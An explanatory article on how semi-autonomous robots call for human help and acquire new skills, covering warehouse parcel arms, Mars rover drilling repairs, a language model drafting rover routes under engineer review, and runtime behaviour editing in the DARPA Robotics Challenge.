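# How semi-autonomous robots call for human help and are given new behaviours

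## What happens when a robot has no routine for the situation

A semi-autonomous robot does part of its work alone and depends on people for the rest. Many such robots work from stored routines, such as "open drawer" or "lift box". These routines are called skills, whether a programmer wrote them as code, a person recorded them as motions or a neural network learned them. A robot's skills, together with the conditions for using each, make up its skill library. No library covers everything, so the robot eventually meets a novel situation, one that differs from those its makers built, trained or tested its skills for ("out of distribution" in research papers). Someone then has to decide what the robot does next and whether it should handle the same situation alone next time.

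### A burst parcel

For example, a robot arm in a parcel depot uses suction cups to lift parcels from a heap and set them one by one on a conveyor. One parcel has burst, and small bottles have rolled out among the other parcels.

The robot first has to detect the problem. Plus One Robotics' *PickOne Brochure*, a sales document for a vision system that guides robot arms, describes a common trigger. The software gives every item in view a confidence score, and when no score is high enough, the software asks a remote worker, whom the company calls a Crew Chief, for help. The arm waits in a safe stop, a state its designers chose to keep risk low until help comes.

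Passing a decision or a task to a person in this way is called an escalation. According to Plus One Robotics' *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-in-the-Loop*, the round trip averages about ten seconds, with four to transfer the picture and six for the Crew Chief to look and answer. Before the company connected its robots to remote staff, somebody had to walk to the machine, and a stoppage lasted minutes. A Plus One robot took 1.45 seconds a pick during an eight-hour livestream in May 2026, according to the trade magazine Inbound Logistics. At that rate, it could pick about seven parcels in the time one call takes.

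A person then decides what to do. If the problem is an unfamiliar package or a confusing heap, the Crew Chief draws an outline around the parcel to pick next and the arm carries on. If bottles have spilled out of a box, an outline won't help, and somebody probably has to walk over and put them back. Plus One Robotics still considers its people the best defence against spilling packages and torn belts.

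The matter can end once the conveyor is clean, but the robot is then no better prepared for the next burst parcel. Engineers can also go on to authoring, which means making a new skill or changing an old one. They might write "set aside damaged parcel", which lifts the parcel slowly and lowers it into a tray. They would check it in simulation, then on a spare arm with parcels they have torn on purpose, and store it in the library only after someone with the authority to approve it has done so. The checks and the approval together are the skill's admission. *ReSkill* (2026), a research system for robot arms, checks revised skills in a similar order, first on the layouts where the old version failed and then on the whole task.

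A person's answer can also change how a robot behaves without anyone writing a skill. Plus One Robotics trains its vision models on the outlines that Crew Chiefs draw. But the company has to fit each on-site software update into the customer's schedule, so here too there is a delay before the robot can use what was learned.

### What the library holds

Operators could record motions for a robot to repeat as early as the late 1970s. *Superman*, by Brooks and Sheridan, described a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for controlling a remote arm. To teach it to unscrew a nut, the operator placed the gripper on the nut, pressed a button to record the position, set the gripping force, and recorded a half turn. The arm then pulled back. If it met resistance above a set level, the nut was still on the bolt, so the program repeated the turn; otherwise, the program ended. The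 operator saved the program as "NUT-OFF" and could later call it up by name.

A learned controller may be a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot motion. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Nomagic, a Warsaw-based warehouse-robot company, had announced its first deployment of a VLA policy. Learning can also improve a single step inside a larger routine. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) used it to refine the candidate picks of a parcel arm in Amazon test cells. Over two million picks, the failure rate was 20% lower than with a rule-of-thumb method. An engineer who has to approve a skill can read code and replay a recording, but can judge a neural network mostly by trying it out.

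Besides the routine itself, a library needs to hold information about when the routine applies. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), each entry contains program code, a description, the skill's origin, counts of its uses and successes, its preconditions and its expected effects. A precondition is a statement that must be true before the skill may start; an expected effect is what should be true once it has finished. For the parcel arm, three entries might look like this:

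| Skill | Preconditions | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move to parcel | Parcel located, path clear | Gripper above parcel |
| Grip parcel | Gripper above parcel, packaging closed | Parcel held |
| Place on belt | Parcel held, space on belt | Parcel on belt |

One way to combine these skills into a job is a finite state machine, which has a list of states (searching, gripping, placing) and rules for moving between them. To add a state such as "set aside damaged parcel", a programmer has to go back through the existing states and write the transitions into and out of the new one. According to *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020), game programmers met this problem early, finding their state machines hard to scale, extend and reuse. They switched to behaviour trees, and roboticists later did the same.

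A behaviour tree keeps the rules in a branching structure above the skills. *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees* (2022) describes how a signal called a tick starts at the root and travels down the branches from left to right. Each node it reaches returns success, failure or running. The nodes at the tips are conditions, such as "parcel held?", and actions, which are the skills. Higher up, sequence and fallback nodes both run their children in order, but a sequence node stops at the first failure and a fallback node stops at the first success.

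A designer can build the tree backwards from the goal. The arm must hold the parcel to place it, grip it to hold it, and be above it to grip it. Each requirement becomes a fallback, which checks whether a condition already holds and, if not, runs a skill to make it hold. On the first tick every condition fails, so "move to parcel" starts and returns running. Once the gripper is in position, "grip parcel" runs. If the parcel slips off the cups on the way to the belt, "parcel held?" fails at the next tick and the tree goes back to gripping, although nobody explicitly programmed it to do so. If the parcel has burst, "packaging closed" fails and no skill can make it true. The fallback then has no children left to try, and the failure passes up to the root unless the designer has added "call a person" as the last child.

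*Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) explains that behaviour trees are tidy because each module only has to know whether it succeeded. As a result, a person called to help is told that the robot failed but not why. Designers have to record the reason separately, as in *ReSkill*, where the execution record links each failure to a node and a cause, such as an empty grasp or a missing observation.

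### Three kinds of gap

The robot can fail to handle the burst parcel in different ways. Its library may have no skill for damaged goods, which is a missing skill. The library may include "grip parcel" but not allow its use on open packaging, which is a failed precondition. Or the packaging may look sound and the cups may grip it, but the parcel comes apart in the air, which is a failed execution.

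Which of these happens depends as much on the library as on the parcel. Preconditions protect only against problems their author thought of, so if whoever wrote "grip parcel" forgot to list "packaging closed", the arm will reach for the burst parcel like any other. The software then has to catch the problem during the motion, when it could have done so before the arm moved.

A runtime monitor is software that watches the robot while it acts and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. It can raise a false alarm or miss a failure. In *ARMBench*, Mitash, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured both errors at an Amazon warehouse. They filmed a suction arm and trained a video model to spot packaging that opened or came apart during a pick. The model caught 73% of these defects and raised a false alarm on 13% of normal picks. The researchers wrote that warehouses typically need over 95% of defects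 caught and false alarms on under 1% of normal picks.

That model was a baseline for others to beat, so little can be inferred from its scores about detectors in 2026, but the reason for such strict requirements remains. At the livestream's pace of 2,488 picks an hour, false alarms on 13% of picks would cause over 300 needless calls an hour, and even 1% would cause about 25. A less sensitive monitor would call less often but miss more defects, and Mitash and colleagues consider a missed defect the more serious mistake.

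Some robots try to solve the problem themselves before calling a person. When an execution fails, *CarryOn* (2026) suspends the VLA policy and runs a recovery skill, which moves the arm to a viewing position, finds the dropped object and tries to pick it up again. The policy resumes only after a check that the gripper holds the object. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) uses trial-and-error learning to produce recovery skills that only need to reach a state from which the robot's planner can continue. When a skill is missing, the system in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* drafts one after repeated failures and immediately stores it with the label "experimental". The skill earns a better rating through later use. In the parcel example, by contrast, approval came before storage. Storing a skill first may be acceptable while a robot is practising, but its first few uses are a particular concern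 when people are nearby.

### What the person may answer

The simplest answer a person can give a robot is yes or no. In a confirmation request, the robot proposes an action or an interpretation of the scene and asks a person to approve or correct it. Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) describes a robot that hands over an object when it is highly certain and otherwise hovers its gripper over its best guess and asks, "this one?"

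A person can also choose among the robot's options. *Robot as Partner*, by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, describes a mobile robot whose range sensors disagree about an obstacle ahead. The robot can wait, look for a way around or drive on, and each may turn out badly. A person who sees the camera image may recognise that driving on is acceptable.

Advice goes further, because the person supplies something the robot had not proposed. The Crew Chief's outline is advice because it shows the robot which parcel comes next but leaves the motion to the robot. Short answers like this let one person help many robots. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a worker puts the number at 20 or more.

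In a takeover, the person controls the robot's motion directly, either on site or remotely. This takes far more attention, and Fong and colleagues note that direct control generally suits only trained experts. The handover can also cause problems. On the MIT arm, the operator's control stick and the remote arm could be in different positions at takeover, so the system needed a transition state to resolve the mismatch.

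Authoring a new skill gives a person the most control, because the skill remains in use after the situation has passed. An error in it can be repeated by every robot that has the skill, whereas a wrong "yes" to a robot's question spoils only one pick.

Software can replace the person at some of these levels. Plus One Robotics collected 6,000 past Crew Chief answers and tested a cloud-based AI system on the same kind of request. Experienced Crew Chiefs rated 80% of its choices acceptable, while their own picks succeed on the first attempt over 95% of the time. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the company judged the gap too wide to let the system answer alone. It is exploring using the system to prepare outlines for people.

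### When stopping is dangerous

A parcel arm can usually stand still without harm, although *Human Intention Recognition for Human Aware Planning in Integrated Warehouse Systems* (2020) warns that an unplanned human intervention can interrupt a whole warehouse. Other machines cannot stop as safely. A car that stops in a junction blocks traffic and may be hit. Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in junctions during a San Francisco blackout. A walking robot needs power to balance, so it falls if the power is cut. Even an arm may drop its load if the suction shuts off with the motors.

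To stop safely, a robot may have to move first, for example by pulling over, sitting down or lowering its load. The stop is also safe only for a limited time. A posture that is safe for ten seconds may drain the battery in an hour, so designers have to know how long help takes to arrive.

### From supervisor to partner

The engineer Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the MIT report, gave the field its older model, supervisory control. A person sets the task, watches and intervenes from time to time, while a computer at the machine makes the fast corrections. This suited undersea robot arms, which are hard to steer directly because the link to the operator is slow. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience.

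All this depends on the supervisor noticing when something is wrong. In the early 2000s, Fong and colleagues objected that if the supervisor didn't notice, a robot in difficulty could only carry on badly or stop. Their alternative, collaborative control, let the robot ask the person questions, each with a priority and an expiry time. If a question went unanswered, the robot could act with more autonomy, which is useful when the operator is busy but risky if the question was important.

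In *Robot, asker of questions* (2003), Fong, Thorpe and Baur watched eight volunteers drive a robot that asked them questions as it moved around a cluttered laboratory. One volunteer, when asked for a new temperature limit, set it very high so as not to be "bothered again". Another stopped answering until the robot refused to move. Some questions expired before the volunteers saw them, and a fluctuating battery voltage made the robot ask the same question repeatedly. A study of eight people in one laboratory cannot show how common such reactions are, but it does show that a safeguard can fail when the robot asks correctly and the person answers carelessly. Fong and colleagues concluded that human help is a limited resource.

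Five questions make it possible to compare robots as different as a Mars rover and a factory arm:

1. What is in the library, and in what form?
2. How does the robot, or anyone watching it, detect a gap?
3. What may the person called do, and what happens if nobody answers?
4. Who or what writes the new skill?
5. Who or what approves it, and on what evidence?

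## Mars rovers: new routines written and tested on Earth

A person on Earth cannot take over a Mars rover's motion because pictures and commands take too long to travel between the planets. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California runs the rovers for NASA. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the average distance as 225 million kilometres, which a radio signal crosses in about twelve and a half minutes. In December 2025 the distance was 362 million kilometres and a signal took about twenty minutes, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

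An operator who saw a boulder ahead of a rover would be seeing the scene as it was twenty minutes earlier, and a stop command would take another twenty minutes to arrive. On 10 December, the rover Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. At that pace, it would have travelled about 65 metres during those forty minutes.

Planners therefore write a sequence of commands in advance, send it through NASA's network of deep-space antennas and see the result once the rover has finished. For a drive, the sequence contains waypoints, which are fixed locations, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Perseverance also has a program called AutoNav, which steers around obstacles between waypoints but works only from the rover's own viewpoint and cannot plan far ahead. A bad route can strand a rover permanently, as happened to Spirit when it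 drove into a sand trap in 2009.

### Limits that stop the rover

Because help from Earth always comes late, software on the rover has to detect trouble and stop the activity, which engineers call fault protection. It is a simple kind of runtime monitor that compares sensor readings with limits people set in advance. One example is the fault protection for the drill on Curiosity, a rover that landed in 2012.

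*A look back, part II* (Abbey, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the drilling routine that Curiosity carried. The arm first presses two posts, called stabilizers, against the rock with a force of 300 newtons, about the weight of 30 kilograms on Earth. The bit then chips out a starter hole at least 4.5 millimetres deep, usually in four to six cycles. After a hardness test, the bit turns about 100 times a minute and hammers 30 times a second, while a motor called the drill feed pushes it forward along rails. The software adjusts the feed to keep the pressure on the bit steady. Drilling stops if the bit advances more slowly than 0.025 millimetres a second, because continuing would wear it out.

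People check other preconditions themselves: whether the rover might slip, whether the rock is stable, and whether anyone has drilled similar rock before, on Mars or on Earth. In the early years, the rover also drilled a test hole about two centimetres deep, and the team examined pictures of the powder because damp or sticky powder could clog the passages to the rover's laboratories.

In 2014, on the mission's 724th sol, or Martian day, this system stopped a drilling attempt on Mars for the first time. The target, a slab the team had named Bonanza King, sank and tilted under the hammering. After three cycles, the force between drill and rock had fallen from 240 newtons to the limit of 150, and the software halted the drill. The team studied the data, gave up on that rock and wrote a gentler routine. It starts at the lowest of six hammering levels, goes up a level when the bit advances too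 slowly and comes down when it advances quickly. Curiosity first used it to drill a full hole on Sol 882.

The engineers made a smaller change after Curiosity had trouble drilling a rock called Marimba. On Sol 1420, the starter hole was only 4 millimetres deep after ten cycles, and the routine timed out. The team allowed the next higher level of hammering, tried again a few centimetres away two sols later and got its sample. By the time Curiosity reached a rock called Sebina, on Sol 1495, the engineers had updated the routine so that the drill would retry at the higher level automatically.

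The limits need revising too. On 27 February 2015, a brief short circuit stopped the arm while it was moving a sample, and JPL's *Testing to Diagnose Power Event in Mars Rover* reported that the rover would stay put for several days of analysis. Engineers later reset the limits on electrical current to tolerate such events, according to Abbey and colleagues, although shorts still interrupted work at two later rocks.

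Stopping is safer for a rover than for most robots because it stands on six wheels with no traffic around it. It also doesn't have to stop everything; after a fault in Curiosity's arm, the cameras and weather instruments continue their planned work.

### The feed motor stalls

On 30 November 2016, Sol 1536, the team told Curiosity to drill its sixteenth sample, at a rock called Precipice. Because the short circuits came from the hammering mechanism, the engineers had written a routine that turned the bit without hammering, and this was its first trial on Mars. If it failed, they planned to drill the same rock with hammering. But both routines depended on the drill's feed, which stalled just after it started moving (Lin, Klein and colleagues, *Remote Diagnosis and Operational Response to an In-Flight Failure*, 2022). The team learned of the stall on 1 December, according to JPL's *Curiosity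 Rover Team Examining New Drill Hiatus* (2016), and some accounts give that as the date of the failure.

At first the problem was a failed execution. Once it was clear that the drill feed would not recover, the problem was also a missing skill, because the library had no routine for drilling without it.

The rover's software had correctly recognised that current was flowing through the motor and nothing was moving, but it could not identify the cause. Lakdawalla (2017), in *Curiosity's balky drill*, reconstructed the investigation from an interview with Steven Lee, the mission's deputy project manager. The team soon suspected a brake inside the feed, in which springs press two plates together and an electromagnet pulls them apart. The brake has no sensor to show whether the plates have separated. The team tried the brake's spare electromagnet, but the feed stalled in the same way. Both magnets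 were unlikely to be faulty, so something, perhaps a loose part or debris, was probably keeping the plates from separating fully.

To learn more, the engineers wanted to try higher voltages, both magnets together and repeated switching. These experiments needed low-level commands that nobody had used on Mars, and the mission requires a trial on a test rover on Earth before any first-time activity. The team also had to consider whether each command might overheat a part or strain the arm. Over four months, it assembled a set of commands it considered safe, while Curiosity kept driving and did other science.

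The repair seemed to be working. By March 2017, the engineers could wind the feed all the way out and back. Then the rover vibrated a scoop of sand for about twenty minutes to sieve it, a routine job it had done several times since the fault. On 29 March, the engineers found that the feed was much worse than before. Lee asked them to continue the repair but also to start working out how to drill without the feed. By June, according to Lin and colleagues, it was clear that the mechanism could not support drilling.

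The alternative still needed the feed to work once more, because the bit had to extend past the stabilizers to reach a rock. The engineers switched the brake on and off many times and pointed the drill at the sky so that gravity might help pull the plates apart. In July, the feed moved 60 millimetres, about half of its range. The team then had to wait three weeks while Mars passed behind the Sun. When the engineers repeated the commands, the feed extended to its full 110 millimetres without sticking. They did not want to pull it back in, because it might stop working after any movement.

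### Drilling with the whole arm

The new skill is called feed-extended drilling. The bit stays extended and the arm pushes it into the rock, which the stabilizers no longer touch. A chief engineer quoted in JPL's *Mars Rover Mission Progresses Toward Resumed Drilling* (2017) said the difficulty was that an arm able to move in five ways had to do the work of a motor that moved in one.

Without the stabilizers, the bit might skid across the surface. If the arm did not push perfectly straight, the hole would curve slightly and grip the bit on its way out. On Earth, the engineers tested the drilling on limestone, siltstone and sandstone. The bit went in fairly straight, but pulling it out put more force on the arm than Curiosity had experienced on Mars, though still within the arm's design limits.

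In the new routine, the arm uses readings from its force sensor to correct sideways pressure as it drills. Previously, the sensor's main use was to stop all arm movement for the day if the force was far higher than expected.

The test rover at JPL is a near-twin of Curiosity, but its force sensor had stopped working before Curiosity's launch, and nobody had needed to replace it. The engineers now had to open the test rover and fit a new one, R&D World reported. Even with the new sensor, the rover could only test routines in Earth's gravity and air, not those of Mars.

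The engineers also needed a new way to get the powder to the laboratories. In the old routine, pulling the bit back lined it up with a device that sieved and portioned the powder. With the bit permanently extended, the powder could no longer reach that device. The engineers considered dropping the powder on the ground and scooping it up, but the scoop moves so slowly that it mostly pushes a pile along. They also considered dropping it on sand and scooping up the mixture, but the sand would have masked the sample in the measurements. They chose instead to hold the bit over a laboratory's inlet and turn it backwards, so that powder trickles out.

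This method gives less control over the quantity of powder. A laboratory may need only as much as half a baby aspirin, according to JPL's *Mars Curiosity's Labs Are Back in Action* (2018). Too little spoils the analysis, and too much can clog the instrument. The method had worked on Earth, but powder falls differently in the thin, dry air of Mars, where the engineers could only estimate the quantity from photographs.

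### First attempts on Mars

The team introduced the new skill on Mars in stages. In October 2017, Curiosity pressed the bit against a rock without drilling and applied small sideways forces so engineers could see how the sensor responded.

Before the first real attempt, Lakdawalla (2018) described the team's plan in *Curiosity update, sols 1927-1971*. The rover would drill, then drop three portions of powder on the ground, where the cameras could show whether the piles were similar in size and the powder was fine enough. The rover would deliver powder to an onboard laboratory only after this check. This protected the instruments, which would be much harder to put right than a spoiled hole.

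JPL's *Curiosity Tests a New Drill Method on Mars* (2018) reported that the first hole, drilled in February 2018, was only about a centimetre deep, too shallow for a full sample. The drill had turned without hammering because the team was saving the hammer for harder rocks. In tests on Earth, the same technique had reached 20 to 40 millimetres. David (2018) reported plans for a second attempt nearby in early March, but they produced no sample. The engineers then added hammering. Lee described the strategy as prototyping the methods "while on the go" (JPL, *NASA's Curiosity Rover Aims to Get Its Rhythm Back*, 2018).

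On 20 May, the drill went about 50 millimetres into a rock called Duluth and collected the first sample since October 2016, according to JPL's *Drilling Success* (2018). Two days later, the team tested the delivery method and improved it again, and powder reached the mineralogy laboratory on 31 May. The chemistry laboratory had received its share by the end of June, when Lakdawalla's *Curiosity update, sols 2027-2092* (2018) reported that the rover had spent 30 days at the site.

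| Date | Step | Earth days since the stall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2016 | Feed stalls | 0 |
| 29 March 2017 | Engineers find the feed much worse and begin to plan for drilling without it | 119 |
| 9 August 2017 | Feed reaches full extension | 252 |
| 17 October 2017 | Bit presses on Martian rock without stabilizers | 321 |
| 26 February 2018 | First hole with the new method | 453 |
| 20 May 2018 | First sample | 536 |
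| 31 May 2018 | Powder reaches the mineralogy laboratory | 547 |

The team spent the first four of these eighteen months trying to restore the old skill, and more than four others getting the feed to extend far enough for a new one to be possible. Most of the remaining time went into rehearsals on Earth and cautious trials on Mars. The signal delay accounted for almost none of the eighteen months. Curiosity's engineers could not send a technician to open or replace the faulty part, as a warehouse operator can with a gripper. They also had few sensors for diagnosing the fault and no second rover on Mars to practise on.

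The first sample, from a single rock, showed that the method could work, but the engineers still had little idea how it would perform in harder rock. After each drilling test, they compared the data with what they had expected and went back to the test rover to improve the routine. Each success on Mars allowed them to try a slightly riskier step.

### Claude plans two drives

People devised the new way of drilling, but in December 2025 JPL tried giving some of the writing to a language model. Anthropic's model Claude planned the routes for two of Perseverance's drives, 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. This was routine work, and nothing on the rover had failed. Every long drive needs a new route, which human planners normally spend considerable time drawing.

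The rover already had the skills to drive from one waypoint to the next, and Claude's task was to decide how to use them. The resulting list of waypoints applies to only one stretch of ground, so it was not a new skill in the sense used here.

JPL's engineers set up the work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and supplied data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude used high-resolution images from a camera orbiting Mars and slope data from digital elevation models, which record the height of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and plotted a path among them. According to Anthropic, Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised the result and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which NASA had based on the general-purpose language XML and developed for earlier Mars rovers.

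Having the model review its own plan in this way can catch a waypoint too close to a visible boulder, but it cannot reveal a hazard missing from the pictures, because the model is using the same material. The plan therefore needed checks based on other information.

### A software replica and a pair of ripples

One check used a digital twin, a detailed software replica of the rover on which engineers try commands before sending them to the real one. Some coding agents test their programs on the robot itself, but the mission could lose its rover if a command went wrong on Mars. According to JPL, engineers ran the drive commands through the twin and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings a spacecraft reports about its own state, to ensure that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation predicted the rover's position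 along the route and checked for hazards, and that the mission uses it every day.

The number does not measure how well the simulation matches Mars, because a software twin can check thousands of readings against a map and still miss soft sand that the map does not show. Curiosity's engineers needed a physical model, with a real drill and real rock, to find out whether the bit would skid, but they could try only a few kinds of rock. A software twin is better suited to a drive, where the rover's behaviour is familiar and the route is new each time.

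Engineers made the second check. Claude had planned part of the route through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The engineers also had ground-level pictures, which showed the ripples more clearly than the view from orbit, and they divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had. Anthropic describes this as one of the minor changes the engineers made before sending the plans to Mars.

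JPL's and Anthropic's accounts do not quite agree. JPL writes that the team created the route "without the input of human route planners" and that the AI used the same imagery and data as those planners. Anthropic writes that Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures from the rover, which human planners normally combine with pictures from orbit. The disagreement about human input may be one of wording. If "input" refers only to the first draft, Claude could have produced that draft alone and engineers could have corrected it afterwards. The disagreement about imagery is harder to reconcile and matters more, because the pictures Claude had not seen were the ones that led to a correction. Anthropic's account is more specific and less flattering to its own product, which is some reason to believe it.

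On either account, people made the final decision. The model drafted the plan, it was tested on the twin, and engineers who had more information than the model changed and approved it. Perseverance then completed both drives. NASA describes the rover's track on a map of the second drive as following the planned route very closely. This shows that the rover could carry out the plan, but not whether a human planner would have found a safer or shorter one.

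JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude in this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. The estimate comes from Anthropic's account, which does not give the hours for either method or specify whether the saving accounts for review time. A saving is plausible because checking a route is usually quicker than drawing one. But if reviewers come to expect good drafts and check them less carefully, they might miss problems such as another corridor between ripples.

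Two successful drives are too few to establish reliability. If drives were independent, a planner whose routes failed one time in three would still complete both 44% of the time. Engineers also corrected the plans before sending them to the rover, so the drives tested the model and its reviewers together. Judging the model alone would require counting how many of its uncorrected drafts, across many drives, would have endangered the rover.

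## The DARPA Robotics Challenge: changing a robot's behaviour during a run

Curiosity's engineers took eighteen months to replace a drilling routine. Operators in the final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge had only minutes to change a routine that didn't work, because each robot had one hour for the entire disaster course.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the contest from 2012 to 2015. It modelled the contest on the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where narrow stairs and debris had blocked the robots. Teams competed in a simulation round and in trials with real robots in 2013, and 23 teams competed in California in June 2015. The course had eight tasks: drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or uneven ground, and climb stairs.

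Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* describes why the 2015 final was harder than the 2013 trials. In the trials, the robots drew power through a cable and stayed in constant contact with their operators. In the final, they carried batteries, and the organisers degraded the radio link for much of the course to imitate a real disaster. Even so, 19 of the 23 teams scored points, and three completed all eight tasks.

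### Between remote control and autonomy

The poor link was meant to stop operators from steering every movement. In *An Approach for Runtime-Modifiable Behavior Control of Humanoid Rescue Robots*, Schillinger (2015) expected hardly any communication indoors, with occasional blackouts. According to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, team WPI-CMU lost its link for at least six minutes even in a zone where the rules provided full communication.

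Letting the robot act on its own was no safer. At the trials, one team used a fixed script for picking up debris. It worked for four pieces, but on the fifth the robot hit a wall that the script didn't account for. A routine that had worked in rehearsal could also fail because of small differences. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that the winning team, KAIST, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell.

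Most of the leading teams therefore divided the work between the operator and the robot. The Robot Report describes the second-placed team, IHMC, as using a sliding scale of autonomy, with a person taking control when the robot seemed stuck. A team could still score well under these rules with more direct control. Team NimbRo, which used more direct control than the teams ahead of it and had nine people controlling the robot during different tasks, came fourth with seven points, although its robot did not attempt the stairs.

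### Behaviours built from blocks

An earlier tool, ROS Commander, let users assemble robot routines without writing code. It runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a collection of free software that many research robots use. Nguyen, Ciocarlie and colleagues built it for home robots and describe it in *ROS Commander (ROSCo)*. An expert user places the robot in front of a drawer or light switch, chooses blocks such as "move head" or "joint trajectory", fills in their settings and connects them into a state machine. The robot uses printed markers in the home to find where to apply the finished behaviour.

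The user can run one block at a time to find a fault, then add what is missing at that step. For instance, the user may not realise that a robot pulling a refrigerator door with one arm might be too weak to break the magnetic seal until the robot tries. Nguyen and colleagues ran six finished behaviours ten times each, with success rates of 80% to 100%. They also tested the system in the home of a man with quadriplegia, who used existing behaviours to automate parts of the test.

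These repairs happen while the user is still creating the behaviour. A rescue robot may meet the same problem halfway through a building, where stopping the program and starting a new one takes time and loses the robot's place in the task. Schillinger wrote FlexBE, the Flexible Behavior Engine, to let an operator change the program without stopping it. He developed it at the Technical University of Darmstadt for Team ViGIR, a German-American team whose robot was an Atlas humanoid built by Boston Dynamics.

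A FlexBE behaviour is a state machine in which each state usually starts one action, and the outcome determines the next transition. A grasping state, for example, might return "grasped", "failed to close" or "failed to grasp", depending on the position of the fingers and the force on them. States also pass data to each other under agreed names, so one state can find a handle and the next can reach for it.

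The state machine is hierarchical, because one state machine can serve as a single state in a larger one. For example, "open door" may be one state in the plan for the course and contain its own states for grasping the handle and pushing. The skill library therefore holds both basic states, which programmers write in Python, and behaviours that people build from them in a graphical editor.

### Permission for each transition

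Each transition has a required autonomy level: off, low, high or full. The operator sets the robot's permitted level and can change it at any time during the run. By Schillinger's definition, the robot takes a transition without approval only if the required level is below the permitted one. If the permitted level is "high", the robot takes a transition marked "low" automatically but needs approval for one marked "high".

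When the permitted level is too low, the robot sends a confirmation request and stays in its current state until the operator answers. The operator can approve the transition, ignore it or force a different outcome. The robot sends each request only once to save bandwidth.

This lets an operator be more cautious without rewriting anything, for example by lowering the permitted level when the robot enters a dark room. However, the levels reflect only the risks the developer expected. If a sensor wrongly reports "grasped" and that transition needs only a low level, the robot carries on without asking the operator.

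### Editing a running behaviour

Some problems need a different sequence of actions, which changing the number of confirmation requests will not provide. To change the sequence, the operator first locks the active state. The locked state continues its action, but if it finishes, FlexBE stores the outcome and does not act on it. A walking robot can therefore complete its walk while someone edits what comes next.

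After locking a state, the operator can add or remove other states, change their settings and required autonomy levels, and redirect transitions. The locked state must stay as it is, although its outcomes may lead elsewhere. If the operator has locked a whole state machine, nothing inside it can change. The operator also cannot change the code behind the basic states, because other behaviours may use it. An operator can therefore combine existing skills in a new way during a run, but cannot use this method to write a new basic skill.

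FlexBE makes several checks before the change takes effect:

1. The editor checks that every outcome leads somewhere and that each state will have the data it needs, whichever path the robot takes to reach it.
2. The operator's computer sends only the differences from the version on the robot, with a checksum, a number calculated from the full program. The robot rebuilds the new version and compares checksums to make sure that nothing went wrong on the way.
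3. The robot prepares the new version while the old one is still running. It confirms that both are versions of the same behaviour, that the old one is locked, and that the locked state also exists, unchanged, in the new one.
4. The software moves the locked state into the new version and stops the old one. Once unlocked, the state follows the new transitions.

If a check fails, the old behaviour keeps running. These precautions protect against a broken program, but a consistent program can still make the robot do the wrong thing. Schillinger also proposed physical preconditions, such as requiring a stable posture before the robot handles an object, but had not yet built them into FlexBE.

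### A door handle that won't turn

Suppose a robot permitted "high" autonomy has to open a door with a lever handle. It finds the lever but grasps it too close to the hinge, so its hand has little leverage and slips off. The behaviour responds to failure by grasping the lever again in the same place.

During the second attempt, the operator sees the problem on camera and locks "turn handle". The hand slips again, FlexBE stores the outcome "failed", and the robot stands at the door. The operator adds "ask for grasp", a state that requests a hand position from a person, and changes two transitions:

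| State and outcome | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Find handle: found | Grasp handle | Grasp handle |
| Grasp handle: grasped | Turn handle | Turn handle, after confirmation |
| Turn handle: turned | Push door | Push door |
| Turn handle: failed | Grasp handle | Ask for grasp |
| Ask for grasp: received | No such state | Grasp handle |

The operator saves the new version and unlocks the behaviour. Once the checks succeed, the stored outcome "failed" leads to "ask for grasp", and the operator marks a point near the end of the lever. The robot grips the lever there and requests confirmation before turning it, because the operator has raised the required level for that transition to "high". The operator confirms, and the robot turns the lever down and pushes the door.

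This repair could still fail if the operator stores the new position under the wrong name. Suppose "grasp handle" reads its target from the entry "grasp pose", but the operator has stored the new position as "new grasp". "Grasp pose" still contains the position from the first attempt, so the editor reports no error and the robot grasps the lever in the same bad place. If the operator instead sets "grasp handle" to read "new grasp", the editor reports an error, because that entry is empty the first time the robot approaches the door.

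The person who writes such a change also approves it, and its first test is on the robot in the field. The editor saves the edited behaviour as ordinary program code, so it can be reused in later runs. A team that wanted to vet the behaviour properly before relying on it again would have to test it after the run, perhaps on several doors.

### Results in simulation and at the final

Schillinger tested editing a behaviour while it ran, using a simulated Atlas robot that repeatedly walked a short distance, took a picture and sent it to the operator. When the robot reached a building too dark for useful pictures, the operator replaced the camera step with a laser scan. The robot completed 22 rounds in just under ten minutes, 16 with the camera and six with the laser, and never had to wait for the edit.

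The operator forgot that the sending step still required a camera picture, but the editor detected the mistake before the new version went to the robot. FlexBE added only about seven bytes a second to the network traffic. The operator's computer keeps its own copy of the state machine, so the robot can report each transition with little more than the number of the outcome.

The test was easy, with a single planned change and walks averaging about 25 seconds. A longer edit would have kept the robot waiting. Schillinger estimated how remote control or a restart would have compared, but tested neither.

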